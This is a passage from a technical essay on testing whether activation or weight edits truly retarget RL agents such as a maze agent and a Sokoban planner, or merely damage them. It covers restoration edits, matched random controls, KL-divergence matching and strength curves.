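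This works best for damage that doesn't depend on the target. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025) describes a method for editing the activations of a trained policy that navigates several robots. Its experiments showed that an edit has to preserve the activations that concern the robot's own dynamics, or the policy produces movements the robot can't physically make. An edit that overwrote those activations would presumably cause this problem wherever it sent the robot, including its original destination.

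The restoration run has to include a detour, because an edit can damage the ability to abandon a bad route while leaving straight routes intact. Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the weights that maintain the Sokoban network's plans. When they increased them too much, the plan got stuck in a loop on a 40×40 level, and the network couldn't back out and explore other paths. (The paper is inconsistent about how much is too much. In the main text, a factor of 1.4 solves a 40×40 level, but in the appendix, 1.2 solves one and 1.4 produces the loop.) A mouse with similar damage might walk straight to O but fail every detour.

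Failure on both sides makes damage likely but doesn't prove it. A shallow edit might be strong enough to override the agent's route-finding at every step, even if the route-finding is intact. A restoration edit of the same kind would then hold the mouse against the left-hand block, just as the original edit held it against the right-hand one. This mouse should go directly to the block and stay there, whereas a damaged mouse is more likely to wander or shuffle. Weakening the edit should also help the mouse with the shallow edit, because its route-finding would control its movement again and still lead to O. But this might also help a damaged mouse, so the mouse's path is probably the better clue.

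In the maze network, attraction to the top-right corner is another possible cause of failed detours. The left-hand detour leads away from the corner, so a mouse with a restoration edit may abandon O for the corner. The unedited mouse is also drawn to the corner, so the comparison has to include its success at O.

### Resampling the cheese-tracking channels

The closest measured case to a restoration edit in the maze network is a resampling experiment that Mini and colleagues ran in 2023. They replaced the activations of the eleven channels that track the cheese with activations the network had produced in a different maze. In one condition, the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, so the new activations specified the original target. In the other, the cheese was somewhere else. Both conditions overwrote 2,816 of the layer's 32,768 activations, and they differed mainly in the target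 that the new values specified.

Mini and colleagues checked in 200 mazes whether the replacement changed the network's preferred action at the decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the top-right corner split. It did so in 11% of cases when the cheese location was the same and in 40% when it was different, a gap far too large to be chance with 200 mazes. We would expect this result if the channels mainly carry the location of the cheese and overwriting them does little other harm.

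However, the 11% doesn't measure damage. A changed preference may be an improvement, such as a switch from the corner to the cheese, and a tiny disturbance can reverse the order of two actions when the network's preferences for them are nearly equal. An unchanged preference at one square also doesn't show that the mouse would complete the route. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels probably weakly influence behaviour through something other than the cheese's location.

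The 40% is also a poor measure of retargeting. Activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere may still favour the same branch at the decision square, so even a perfectly effective replacement might not change the action. When the replacement does change the action, the mouse may not be heading for the new location. In most of the examples that used activations from a maze with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse went to the top right.

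The results for whole mazes are weaker. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and repeated the measurement with eleven channels chosen at random from the rest of the layer.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same location | Cheese in a random location |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

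The cheese's location matters for the cheese-tracking channels and makes almost no difference for the others, which supports the main finding. But changing the location increases the effect by only about two-fifths, whereas at decision squares the effect nearly quadruples. Replacing the cheese-tracking channels with activations from the same cheese location also disturbs the network more than replacing random channels does. If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 0.88% effect of this same-location replacement should have been close to zero.

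In their longer blog post, Mini and colleagues say that one of them had expected stronger numbers. They suspect the channels they picked have an unusually large influence on actions in general, which would raise both figures in the top row. They also note that the average can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at important squares. That seems a fair defence, since most squares in a maze are in corridors where the mouse has little to decide, and including those squares would dilute any effect at the junctions.

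For detours, the more serious limitation is that the replacement activations came from the network itself, running in another maze. An activation that a researcher sets to +5.5 by hand may be well outside the usual range. The resampling results therefore suggest that copying natural activations does little harm, but they don't show that hand-made edits are equally harmless.

### Goal circuits that the edit misses

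A restoration edit has an advantage over an edit to a new target because the rest of the network may already be steering the agent toward O. The maze network represents the cheese redundantly, and the 11 known channels are probably not the only ones involved. Mini and colleagues found that setting one of them to zero reduced cheese-seeking reliably but only slightly. In the Sokoban network, eight channels mainly represent target locations and 20 represent where boxes will go.

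If the cheese is on O, the circuits that a researcher didn't edit still steer the mouse toward O. The mouse could therefore reach O after the restoration edit even if the edit contributed nothing, and could fail to reach N mainly because those circuits were steering it toward O.

The conflict between channels may itself damage navigation. Mini and colleagues note that the network could have used the cheese's location to work out where the top-right corner is. If it had, navigation could have degraded seriously when one channel placed the cheese on the left and another placed it on the right. They raise this as a possibility that evidently didn't occur, at least not badly enough to prevent retargeting, but it might in another network. A restoration edit would miss such damage, because all the channels agree when the cheese is on O.

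At the same strength setting, the restoration edit disturbs the network less than the edit at N. When cheese is on O, the cheese-tracking channels already have high activations there, so raising one to +5.5 is a smaller change than raising the corresponding activation at N from near or below zero.

Removing the cheese from the maze reduces all three problems. No circuit then detects cheese on O, both edits have to attract the mouse to an empty square, and the activations at O and N start from more similar values. Mini and colleagues tested their edits without cheese, so in their heatmaps for those edits, a square where cheese had been is already the same as any other. For a recurrent agent, the researcher should remove the object before the first move, since the network might otherwise remember it.

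Without the cheese, the mouse is still attracted to the top-right corner, because that attraction doesn't depend on a visible object. The empty maze is also unfamiliar, because every training maze contained cheese. Experimenters should therefore also run the unedited mouse in the empty maze to get base rates for O and N.

It is better to run the restoration edit both with and without the cheese. If the mouse takes the detour to O in both cases, the edit can direct its route-finding to an empty square, and something other than the editing method must explain a failure at N. If the mouse takes the detour only when the cheese is present, the other circuits were probably doing the navigating. That would be some evidence against severe damage, because the edit left those circuits able to work, but it wouldn't show that the edit can set a target.

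The mouse's attraction to the real cheese also depends on how much of the channel the edit overwrites. Setting a single activation leaves the channel's response to the real cheese in place. When Mini and colleagues replaced the channel's other values as well, retargeting worked about equally well and the mouse was slightly less attracted to the real cheese. Overwriting the whole channel therefore reduces the cheese's influence somewhat in a maze where the researcher can't remove it.

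### Why an opposing edit may not cancel the first

One advantage of an opposing edit over a restoration edit is that the suspected edit stays active. If the mouse takes the detour to O with both edits active, the edit to N can't have destroyed the mouse's ability to navigate.

The opposing edit can't just be the original edit with its sign reversed. If the original adds a vector v to the activations h, subtracting v at the same layer and moment gives h + v − v = h, which only cancels the edit. An edit that sets an activation to a fixed value, however, discards the old value. Setting an activation to +5.5 and then subtracting 5.5 leaves zero, whatever the old value was.

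Reversing the sign of an edit may not reverse its effect on behaviour. Mini and colleagues found this with their cheese vector, which they computed by recording the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with cheese in the maze and once without, and taking the difference. They then added or subtracted this vector at every step. In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting it made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect on that probability.

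At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. The activations change as the mouse moves but the vector doesn't, so elsewhere the subtraction no longer gives that exact result. In some mazes, the mouse with the vector subtracted behaved just like a mouse in a maze without cheese, but in at least one it didn't.

Mini and colleagues suggest that the vector affects whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would stop the network from detecting the cheese, while adding it would only signal cheese that the network has already detected. This fits their finding that a vector from one maze also works in another if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. The explanation is plausible, but they don't test it directly.

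Turner, one of the maze researchers, found the reverse asymmetry in a follow-up post, *Maze-solving agents* (2023). He computed a "top-right vector" from the difference between a maze with a path to the extreme top-right corner and the same maze without one. Adding the vector attracted the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did almost nothing, and Turner couldn't explain why. If the network ignored added signals that it already had, adding the vector should have had little effect on a mouse already inclined to go to the corner. Perhaps the original maze had no path to the extreme corner, so the vector supplied a signal that was missing.

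Adding the cheese vector while the cheese is visible is a restoration edit, and it does no harm at the decision square. But it has no visible benefit either, so later layers could be ignoring it. A more informative test would add the vector in the same maze after removing the cheese. The agent's first move would be a trivial result, because the vector exactly restores the missing activations at the starting square. Any attraction to the empty square later in the run would show that the vector can set a target by itself.

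Two edits can be combined without making behaviour incoherent, at least in this network. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the effects were roughly additive, and the mouse both ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. But these edits didn't conflict, since a mouse that ignores the cheese tends to go to the corner anyway. Edits to O and N would conflict, and a mouse that dithered between them might still be able to navigate well, so success with an opposing edit is much more informative than failure.

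An opposing edit may damage the network before it becomes strong enough to override a strong original edit. Turner found that in one maze, the top-right vector still gave roughly reasonable behaviour at ten times its normal strength, but at twenty times the mouse became much more likely to go down or left.

### Weight edits

The informative test of a weight edit is to start from the edited agent and write the original target back in by the same method. Loading a saved copy of the original weights would instead restore the original agent exactly, so its success on a detour would not be evidence about the edit. If the researcher loads the copy in the middle of a level, a recurrent agent may again retain a trace of the edit in its internal state.

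For the Craftax agent, this would mean training a copy of the edited agent on the original reward and transplanting the same number of weights as before. Starting from the unedited agent would be a weaker test. That agent already does well on its original reward, so further training would probably change its weights very little and leave little to transplant.

Most evidence about such round trips comes from editing facts stored in language models. *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) changes a fact, changes it back by the same method and checks what is different. It uses questions with several correct answers and compares the probabilities the model gives them before and after the two edits. If the return edit merely forces one answer to the top, the other correct answers will have lost probability. The survey *Editing the Mind of Giants* (2024) includes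 this procedure among its tests for side effects.

Editing a model back to its original target often leaves traces of earlier edits. *OneEdit* (2024) cites earlier work in which most methods of the time left remnants of old edits when they changed the same fact repeatedly. Its system stores the weight change from each edit so that it can remove that exact change before making another. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that repeated edits still leave residues that make it permanently harder to return the model to an earlier state.

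They also found a result resembling shallow retargeting. An edited model would often produce the new answer when asked an open question but choose the old one when given both as options. In their terms, the model complies on the surface while its original belief survives. If a weight edit to an agent works this way, the original target is still in the weights, and a return edit needs to change little. Success would then be weak evidence that the method can set a target, for the same reason as in a maze where the cheese is still visible.

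Damage may also depend on how far the edit moves the target. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) tested edits on models trained on synthetic facts. Even edits that corrected an error lowered accuracy on other facts, both related and unrelated. Edits that contradicted what the model had learned did more harm the further the new answer was from the old one. If agents behave similarly, returning an agent to a familiar target could do less damage than moving it to a distant one, and a successful restoration edit would lead us to underestimate the damage done by the edit to N. Testing restoration edits to several targets at different distances, all of which the agent pursued before the edit, would help check this.

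When the agent fails after a return edit, either edit could be responsible. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) found that re-editing was more likely than a method designed to reverse particular edits to damage other edits that should have stayed in place. A researcher who saved the weights at each stage can separate the two changes by applying only the return edit's change to the original weights. If that agent can take detours and the agent with both changes can't, the return edit alone isn't enough to cause the damage.

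A successful detour is harder to interpret when the method involves training, as it does for the Craftax agent. Training on the original reward might repair navigation that the first edit had damaged, and the transplant could copy the repair along with the target. Limiting the number of transplanted weights makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Activation edits avoid this problem because they involve no training.

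## Comparing the edit with equally disruptive edits that set no target

A large enough change to a network's activations will usually make its agent fail a detour, whatever target the change was meant to set. A matched disruption control is an edit that disturbs the network as much as the edit being tested but sets no new target, such as shifting the activations in a random direction. It is used to estimate how much of the failure comes from the disturbance alone.

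A control edit sets no target, so the researcher gives the mouse cheese to look for. In the earlier example, the unedited mouse reaches cheese on N by the detour in 70% of runs, and the edited mouse reaches N in 15%. If mice with control edits still reach cheese on N in 65% of runs, a disruption of this size lowers the success rate by about 5 percentage points, and something else must explain the other 50. If they reach it in only 20%, disruption alone could explain nearly all of the drop from 70% to 15%. The researcher also needs to run the control-edited mice without cheese, because the disruption may happen to push them towards N.

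### Why equal size does not mean equal disruption

The simplest way to match two edits is to give them the same norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the activations). But later layers respond strongly to some changes and hardly at all to others, so two edits of equal norm can have very different effects. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) expresses the unwanted part of an edit's effect as (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where h and x are the activations before and after the edit and Σ gives more weight to directions that the network uses heavily. In a language model, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as this quantity rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9.

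A better match compares what the edits do to the network's outputs. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If p(a) is the probability of action a before the edit and q(a) is its probability afterwards, then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log[p(a) / q(a)]

The sum runs over all the actions. It is zero if the edit changes no probabilities and grows as the two sets of probabilities become more different. For example, if a mouse goes right with probability 0.7 and makes each of three other moves with probability 0.1, and an edit lowers the first probability to 0.4 and raises each of the others to 0.2, the divergence is about 0.18.

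Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, use this measure to match edits to language models. They compute it on neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the behaviour under study, and adjust the strength of every edit until its divergence lies between 0.09 and 0.11. They also explain what goes wrong with equal norms. For a small edit of strength c in direction v,

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, records how sharply the output probabilities respond to small changes in each direction. Matching norms fixes c but leaves vᵀFv free. If vᵀFv is 0.02 for one direction and 0.50 for another, edits of strength 1 produce divergences of 0.01 and 0.25. The first edit would have to be five times as strong to match the second.

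The formula can fail for large edits and for directions to which the network barely responds. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026), in *Policy Gradient Steering*, used it for several kinds of edit, with a target divergence of 0.1. Most had divergences between 0.091 and 0.097, but one kind averaged 0.138 with a standard deviation of 0.097, because the formula predicted almost no response in one of that edit's directions. It is safer to measure the divergence after the edit and adjust the strength, as Luo and colleagues did.

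In a maze, a good edit is supposed to change the mouse's actions, so the researcher should measure the divergence on squares where the routes to N and O begin with the same move, such as those inside a dead end that contains neither. A clean edit would not change the mouse's behaviour there. These squares should be in separate mazes without blocks. In the small maze, the squares between S and the block also meet the condition, since the mouse has to turn back from them to reach either target, but a shallow edit pushes it the wrong way there. Matching the edits on those squares would force the control to reproduce the failure it is meant to help explain.

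Editing the same number of channels doesn't guarantee equal disruption either. In Mini and colleagues' resampling experiment, replacing the eleven cheese-tracking channels disturbed the network more than replacing eleven random ones, even when the cheese's location stayed the same.

### Random directions and shuffled labels

In a layer with thousands of activations, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the real edit, so it contains almost nothing of the real edit's target, but it may still change the behaviour. Luo and colleagues tested an edit meant to make a language model agree less readily with its user. On average, 320 random directions at the same KL divergence moved the score 26.5% as far as the edit did. About a quarter of the edit's apparent effect could therefore come from any disturbance of that strength.

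Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found average effects close to zero for random directions matched to the real edits in either norm or KL divergence. The difference may be partly due to how the two studies averaged their results. Raj combined edits meant to increase a behaviour with edits meant to reduce it. A disturbance that always raised the score would seem to help the first kind and hinder the second, so its effects would roughly cancel in the average. The same could happen in the maze network if random edits tend to send the mouse to the top-right corner. These edits would look successful for targets near the corner and unsuccessful for the rest, so the control results should be reported separately for each target.

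Another common control shuffles the labels of the examples used to build an edit. Many edits are averages of differences between paired activations, such as those from mazes with and without cheese. To shuffle the labels, the researcher flips a coin for each pair to decide which activation to subtract from the other, then rescales the average to match the original edit's strength. This keeps the examples and the procedure but is supposed to remove the target.

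Often it doesn't. If most of the differences point in a similar direction, the shuffled average will lie close to the same line, and the rescaling restores its strength. Luo and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two edits in the same direction, 0 for edits at right angles and −1 for opposites. A quarter of their shuffled edits had a similarity above 0.5 to the real one. Only four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real edit, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. Using more pairs doesn't necessarily help. The spread of similarities depends mainly on

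A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the direction of the unshuffled average and rms is the root mean square. The number of pairs cancels out. For this edit, A was 0.606 and the measured spread was 0.577.

When an edit comes from a single pair, as Mini and colleagues' cheese vector did, shuffling the pair's labels gives either the same vector or its exact reverse, so there is no usable shuffled control.

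Raj's results also suggest that shuffled labels make a harder comparison, though not necessarily a fairer one. Of 109 edits to four language models, 105 had effects above the 97.5th percentile of their norm-matched random controls. The number was 92 for KL-matched random controls and 79 for shuffled-label controls. These percentiles are rough estimates because each edit had only 20 controls of each kind.

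KL-matched random directions seem the best default control for a detour test. Researchers who also use shuffled edits should report how similar those edits are to the real one, because a shuffled edit that keeps half the target will make the real edit look less specific than it is.

Showing that the real edit is unusual takes a fair number of controls. Luo and colleagues use the formula (1 + k) / (B + 1), where B is the number of control edits and k is how many of them have at least as large an effect as the real one. With five controls, the smallest possible value is 1/6, which is weak evidence even though it requires the real edit to have a larger effect than every control. The minimum is about 0.048 with 20 controls and 0.01 with 99.

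### Redirecting the Sokoban agent

Bush and colleagues ran the most relevant comparison on an agent that plans routes. It includes two sets of 200 levels, each made by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. In the Agent-Shortcut levels, the player can reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the Box-Shortcut levels, three boxes are next to their marked squares, and the player can push the fourth to its square by a short route or a long one. The unedited agent takes the short route in both sets.

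The edits came from linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read the agent's plans from its activations. A probe learns one vector for each class it can predict, and adding that vector to a square's activations should make the network represent that class there. To discourage the short route, Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" to squares on that route, so that the agent would represent that it would never step on them or never push a box from them. To encourage the long route, they used the vector for its first move.

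For the control, they took vectors from randomly initialised probes, scaled them to a similar norm and added them to the same squares. They repeated the experiment with five trained and five random probes. The table gives the average percentage of levels the agent solved by the longer route, with standard deviations across probes.

| Edited layer | Agent-Shortcut, trained | Agent-Shortcut, random | Box-Shortcut, trained | Box-Shortcut, random |
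|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 ± 0.5 | 33.7 ± 32.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 31.5 ± 13.9 |
| 2 | 90.1 ± 1.9 | 29.8 ± 36.8 | 72.7 ± 1.1 | 30.9 ± 25.8 |
| 3 | 98.8 ± 0.0 | 27.8 ± 37.9 | 80.6 ± 2.4 | 4.1 ± 5.4 |

The trained probes did better than the random vectors in every column. In the third layer they succeeded 80.6% of the time against 4.1%, a gap that is hard to attribute to anything but the content of the vectors. The other random results are less reassuring. For five success rates to have a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, at least one must be about 69% or higher. So at least one set of random vectors sent the agent the long way round in more than two-thirds of the Agent-Shortcut levels, and the agent still solved them.

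This is probably because the control kept part of the target. The random vectors had no meaning, but they were still on the short route at every step. Anything that disrupts the network's representation of those squares could leave the long route as the best remaining plan. A stricter control would also put the vectors on squares away from both routes. In the maze network, the position of the edited activation specifies the target, so a control should likewise use a random position as well as a random channel. The spread may also be because the random vectors had similar norms but not necessarily similar effects on the network's outputs, and some may have had almost no effect.

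The measure itself makes the results harder to interpret, because an edit counts as successful only if the agent takes the longer route and then solves the level. The success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(longer route) × P(solves the level | longer route)

A result of 98.8% means both factors are at least that high, but the 56.2% for the first layer is harder to interpret. The edit could have redirected the agent in about 60% of levels, with the agent solving about 94% of those, or redirected it in about 94%, with the agent solving only about 60% of those. The second case would suggest capability damage.

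The low rates for random probes are ambiguous in the same way. An agent would score zero if it ignored the random vectors and solved every level by the short route, but also if the vectors reduced it to pushing boxes into corners. So we can't tell from the scores whether the random edits were more or less damaging than the trained ones. A detour study could avoid this by separately counting levels solved by the intended route, levels solved by another route, and levels not solved.

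### Any change of action and the intended change

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for single moves. The researchers studied gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a text grid world where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. At each step the model wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four moves. The researchers edited its activations over the last 12 or so tokens (word fragments) of the reasoning.

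A classifier predicted quite well from these activations how decided the model was between the four moves. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for predictions from the length of the reasoning. Changing the model's move by editing the activations was much harder. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal norm. Copying in a small part of the activations from a situation where the model preferred another move never produced the intended change.

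Copying the whole 12-token state changed the move in 25.0% of cases and produced the intended move in 20.8%. For comparison, Okcu and colleagues deleted part of a layer, an edit with no intended move. Deletion changed the move more often, in up to 29.2% of cases. If those changes had been spread evenly over the other three moves, each would have appeared in about 10% of cases. When copying the state changed the move, it produced the intended one five-sixths of the time, so it did redirect the model, though not often.

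In a maze, the share of runs in which the mouse no longer goes to O measures any change, while the share in which it goes to N measures the intended change. An edit that keeps the mouse from O in 80% of runs but brings it to N in 15% may have done little more than disrupt it, yet would look like a success if only the 80% were reported.

The negative result for steering has limits. The classifier measured how decided the model was, not which move it favoured, so it's less surprising that edits at the same place failed to control the move. Okcu and colleagues also note that they had no steering direction known to work in this model, so they couldn't confirm that their setup would detect success. They did show that the choice was easy to change through the reasoning text. When they added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to it in 62.5% of cases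 even where it had given its eventual move a probability of at least 95%. A neutral sentence of similar form, which serves as a matched verbal control, changed the preferred move in 9.6% of cases overall.

### Steering a policy between two routes

Poupart and colleagues studied a much smaller network that had learned to walk from a start square to a goal by an upper or a lower route, each four moves long. The unedited policy took the upper route 43% of the time, and the researchers wanted to make it prefer one route or the other.

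Subtracting the activations of lower-route runs from those of upper-route runs didn't work. The network has no memory, so its activations at the fork are the same whichever way the agent goes next. They differ only after the choice, and the differences reflect where the agent has ended up. An edit built from these differences left the agent taking the upper route 41% of the time.

The method that Poupart and colleagues propose works from the actions instead:

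v = E[(G − b) ∇ₕ log π(a | o)]

The gradient ∇ₕ log π(a | o) is the change in activations h that would most increase the probability of the recorded action a, given the observation o. G is the reward that followed, which is higher for runs along the preferred route, and b is a baseline such as the average reward. The resulting vector v makes well-rewarded actions more likely. It raised use of the upper route to 82%, and reversing it raised use of the lower route to 83%. The average path to the goal grew only from 4.36 to 4.54 moves.

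The action probabilities for individual squares suggest that the vector encodes something closer to "go up" than "take the upper route", even though this result looks like redirection without damage. At the start, the edit towards the upper route raised the probability of moving up from 42% to 73%. At the top-right square, where the agent has to go down to reach the goal, the edit lowered the probability of moving down from 93% to 75% and raised the probability of moving up from 5% to 19%. Here the agent only wastes an occasional move, but on a detour that required it to turn back down, a stronger version of the vector could keep it moving up into the wall.

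Luo and colleagues found a similar substitution in language models. Their edit was meant to help a model correct mistaken users. In all four combinations of model and measure, it raised the model's score when the user was wrong, but in three of them it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the edit had probably made the model contradict users in general. Matched controls can't detect this kind of error because they test whether an edit has a specific effect, not whether that effect is the intended one.

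In the two-route world, random edits gave 45% for the upper route, but Poupart and colleagues chose the strength of each method separately, so these weren't matched controls. They did match the divergence of the random and real edits in a football game, where they edited a team's policy to make it pass more. The unedited team completed 6.0 passes per match, the team with random edits 5.6 and the team with the real edit 29.8. The random edits raised attempted passes from 12.8 to 17.8 without raising completed ones, while the real edit raised attempts to 64.0 and left the completion rate at about 47%. The figures vary widely between matches, but counting attempts and completions separately is a good way to distinguish a change in what a team tries to do from a change in how well it does it.

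None of these edits gives an agent a new goal. Both routes in the grid world lead to the original goal, and neither is blocked.

### Strength curves

An edit that fails at one strength may be too weak or too strong. A strength curve plots redirection and navigation together, using tests repeated over a range of strengths. The useful range is where redirection has risen and navigation has not yet fallen.

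In the maze, redirection is how often the edited mouse reaches N with the corridor open. Navigation is harder to measure under the real edit, because a mouse heading for N can't also show how well it finds other targets. One solution is to make new control edits for each strength, match their KL divergence to the real edit's, and test the control-edited mice on the detour with cheese on N. The figures below are invented.

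| Strength | Real edit, N by the open corridor | Control edits, cheese on N by detour | Real edit, N by detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 70% | 8% |
| 2 | 75% | 68% | 12% |
| 4 | 85% | 62% | 14% |
| 8 | 60% | 25% | 5% |

At strengths 2 and 4, the edit redirects the mouse, but the mouse rarely reaches N by the detour. An equally disruptive edit with no target does little harm at these strengths, so the pattern fits shallow retargeting. If the last column had risen to 60% at strength 4, the failures at strengths 1 and 2 would have meant only that the edit was too weak. A researcher who tested only strength 8 might attribute the failures to damage, which would be correct at that strength but not at 2 and 4.

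If redirection rises only once navigation has begun to fall, the curves can't separate the two explanations at any edit strength. Control edits also measure only general disturbance, so they wouldn't detect that an edit happened to disrupt the route-finding part of the network especially strongly. Restoration edits at the same strengths would help check for this.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, offer an account of why strong edits cause damage. They suppose that the activations a network produces in training occupy a small region of all the possible ones, and that later layers can reliably process only activations in or near that region. An edit moves the activations along a straight line, which sooner or later leaves the region. For an edit of strength m ≥ 0, they describe the remaining validity of the activations as

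D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)² / L₊)^(−p₊)

Here m₊ is the point where the line comes closest to the region, L₊ sets how far the edit can go before validity, D(m), drops, and p₊ sets how steeply it then falls. Negative strengths have their own three constants. The model's preference for the edit's target, in log-odds, is (αm + β)D(m) + b, and its general competence is β′D(m) + b′, with separately fitted constants. Preference therefore rises almost linearly while D stays close to 1, then levels off or collapses as D falls. Competence can only decline as D falls.

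A detour test should probably use an edit strength below the one that redirects most, because that strength may already be too high. With m₊, β and b at 0, α and p₊ at 1, and L₊ at 4, preference is m / (1 + m²/4). It peaks at m = 2, where validity has fallen to one half. At m = 1, the edit reaches 80% of the maximum preference and keeps 80% of its unedited validity.

These curves usually explain more than 95% of the variation in Xu and colleagues' measurements on two language models, and they fit weight edits as well as activation edits. But the preference curve has nine adjustable constants, and the distance from the training region appears only through some of them, so the good fit is stronger evidence for the shape of the curves than for the proposed reason behind it. A more direct test in the maze network would be to record activations from thousands of ordinary mazes and check whether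 navigation fails when edited activations fall outside their range.

### Choosing a strength by how much ability it costs

Raj used an explicit rule to choose the strength of each edit. Raj tried eight nonzero strengths, four in each direction, and kept those whose loss on three general benchmarks stayed within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, even at the worst-case end of its 95% confidence interval. From these, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect on behaviour, then fixed it and tested it on new questions.

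| Budget | Edits with a usable strength (of 56) | Still effective and within budget on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The effects on behaviour mostly carried over to the new questions. At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 edits still worked, but only 9 stayed within the permitted loss. Raj notes that some of these failures may reflect wide confidence intervals and not real damage. Wide intervals would be a serious problem in a small maze study. With 100 runs per condition and success rates around 70%, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, which is too large to verify a 1- or 3-point budget. The edit strength should still be chosen on one set of mazes and tested on another.

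Staying within the budget on the chosen benchmarks didn't protect other abilities. At the 3-point budget, accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems fell by an average of 10.24 points, though the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. The models also became worse at predicting ordinary text, and stronger edits increased this effect.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) used a similar rule, choosing the strength that produced the most honesty or compassion while keeping the text at least 90% as coherent as normal. Steering every token equally still degraded the models' general abilities more than steering only the tokens whose activations were on the wrong side of a boundary. Selective steering might not suit the maze network, since a mouse with no memory could turn back towards O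 at the first square where the edit was off.

Open mazes, like Raj's three benchmarks, could fail to reveal the damage that matters. The navigation curve therefore has to be measured in blocked mazes, with detours about as long as the one in the final test.

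## Where the edit enters the agent's route-finding

In the comparisons so far, a researcher changes something in the network and counts where the agent ends up. Researchers now understand enough of the Sokoban agent's internals to ask more directly whether an edit acts before the agent finds a route, while it is finding one, or afterwards, when it picks its next move.

In a simplified model, the agent takes a target g and a map m of the walls, finds a route r = ρ(g, m), and selects its next move a = σ(r) from that route. An edit can change g, r or a. In the small maze with the corridor open, any of these changes could send the mouse to N, but their effects should differ once a wall blocks the corridor.

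If the edit sets g to N, the new wall changes the map to m′, and the network computes ρ(N, m′), which is the detour. If the edit instead writes a route into r, such as "right" on every square between S and N, the wall makes that route wrong. A strong edit would hold the route in place anyway and take the mouse to the block. With a weak edit, the network might discard the blocked route and find another, but its target is still O, so the new route would lead to O. If the edit sets a to "right", the mouse walks right until something stops it. (With the corridor open, that happens to be the outer wall next to N, so the mouse looks as if it has arrived.)

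| What the edit changes | Corridor open | Corridor blocked, same edit | The network's plan in the blocked maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target, before route-finding | Walks to N | Takes the detour to N | Bends round the block to N |
| The route, during route-finding | Walks to N | Stops at the block, or goes to O if the edit is weak | Runs through the block, or leads to O |
| The next move, after route-finding | Walks to N | Stops at the block | Leads to O, but the mouse doesn't follow it |

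The last two rows are both shallow retargeting. In the first, the edit does what John Wentworth proposed in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which is to find the search process inside an AI and set its input to the target you want. These predictions assume that the edit does no damage and that the network has separate stages, which it may not.

### How the Sokoban network finds a route

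Taufeeque and colleagues gave the most detailed account of such a process in 2025. Their network has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers, and each channel is a grid that corresponds to the board. The researchers inspected every channel and classed 59 as path channels. Twenty of these hold the planned movements of boxes, ten hold the agent's own movements, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37, eight mainly mark targets, eight hold the next move, and 21 are channels the researchers couldn't interpret.

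Most path channels each represent a single direction. A high activation on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Together, the channels are like arrows drawn across the board. Some channels hold moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and others hold moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan to push boxes from the same square in different directions at different times.

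The plan starts with filters that detect boxes and targets in the picture of the board. These filters place the first few arrows, leading away from the boxes and into the targets. Other filters then extend each chain of arrows one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, until two chains meet. They extend a chain more strongly in a straight line than around a turn, so a chain tends to turn only when it can't continue straight. Each filter covers a 3×3 patch, so one application extends the plan by one square. The network applies its filters many times per move, and on one 20×20 level the chains had grown 7 to 10 squares within the first four steps.

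Walls produce negative values in the path channels, which stop a chain of arrows from growing into the walls. The filters that extend a chain also carry these negative values back along it, removing the last few arrows until a different branch can replace them. In the 20×20 level, a chain growing back from the target reached a junction where it could continue up or turn left. It continued up, hit a wall, turned right and hit another wall. The negative value from the second wall spread back and weakened the upward branch. The chain then took the left branch and joined the chain coming from the box.

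When the researchers forced the values at that second wall to be positive, the network didn't back out, and its plan ran through the wall. They repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which part of a plan lost more than half its activation in one step, just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-range channels and 48.9% in the short-range ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative values in the short-range channels also have other uses.

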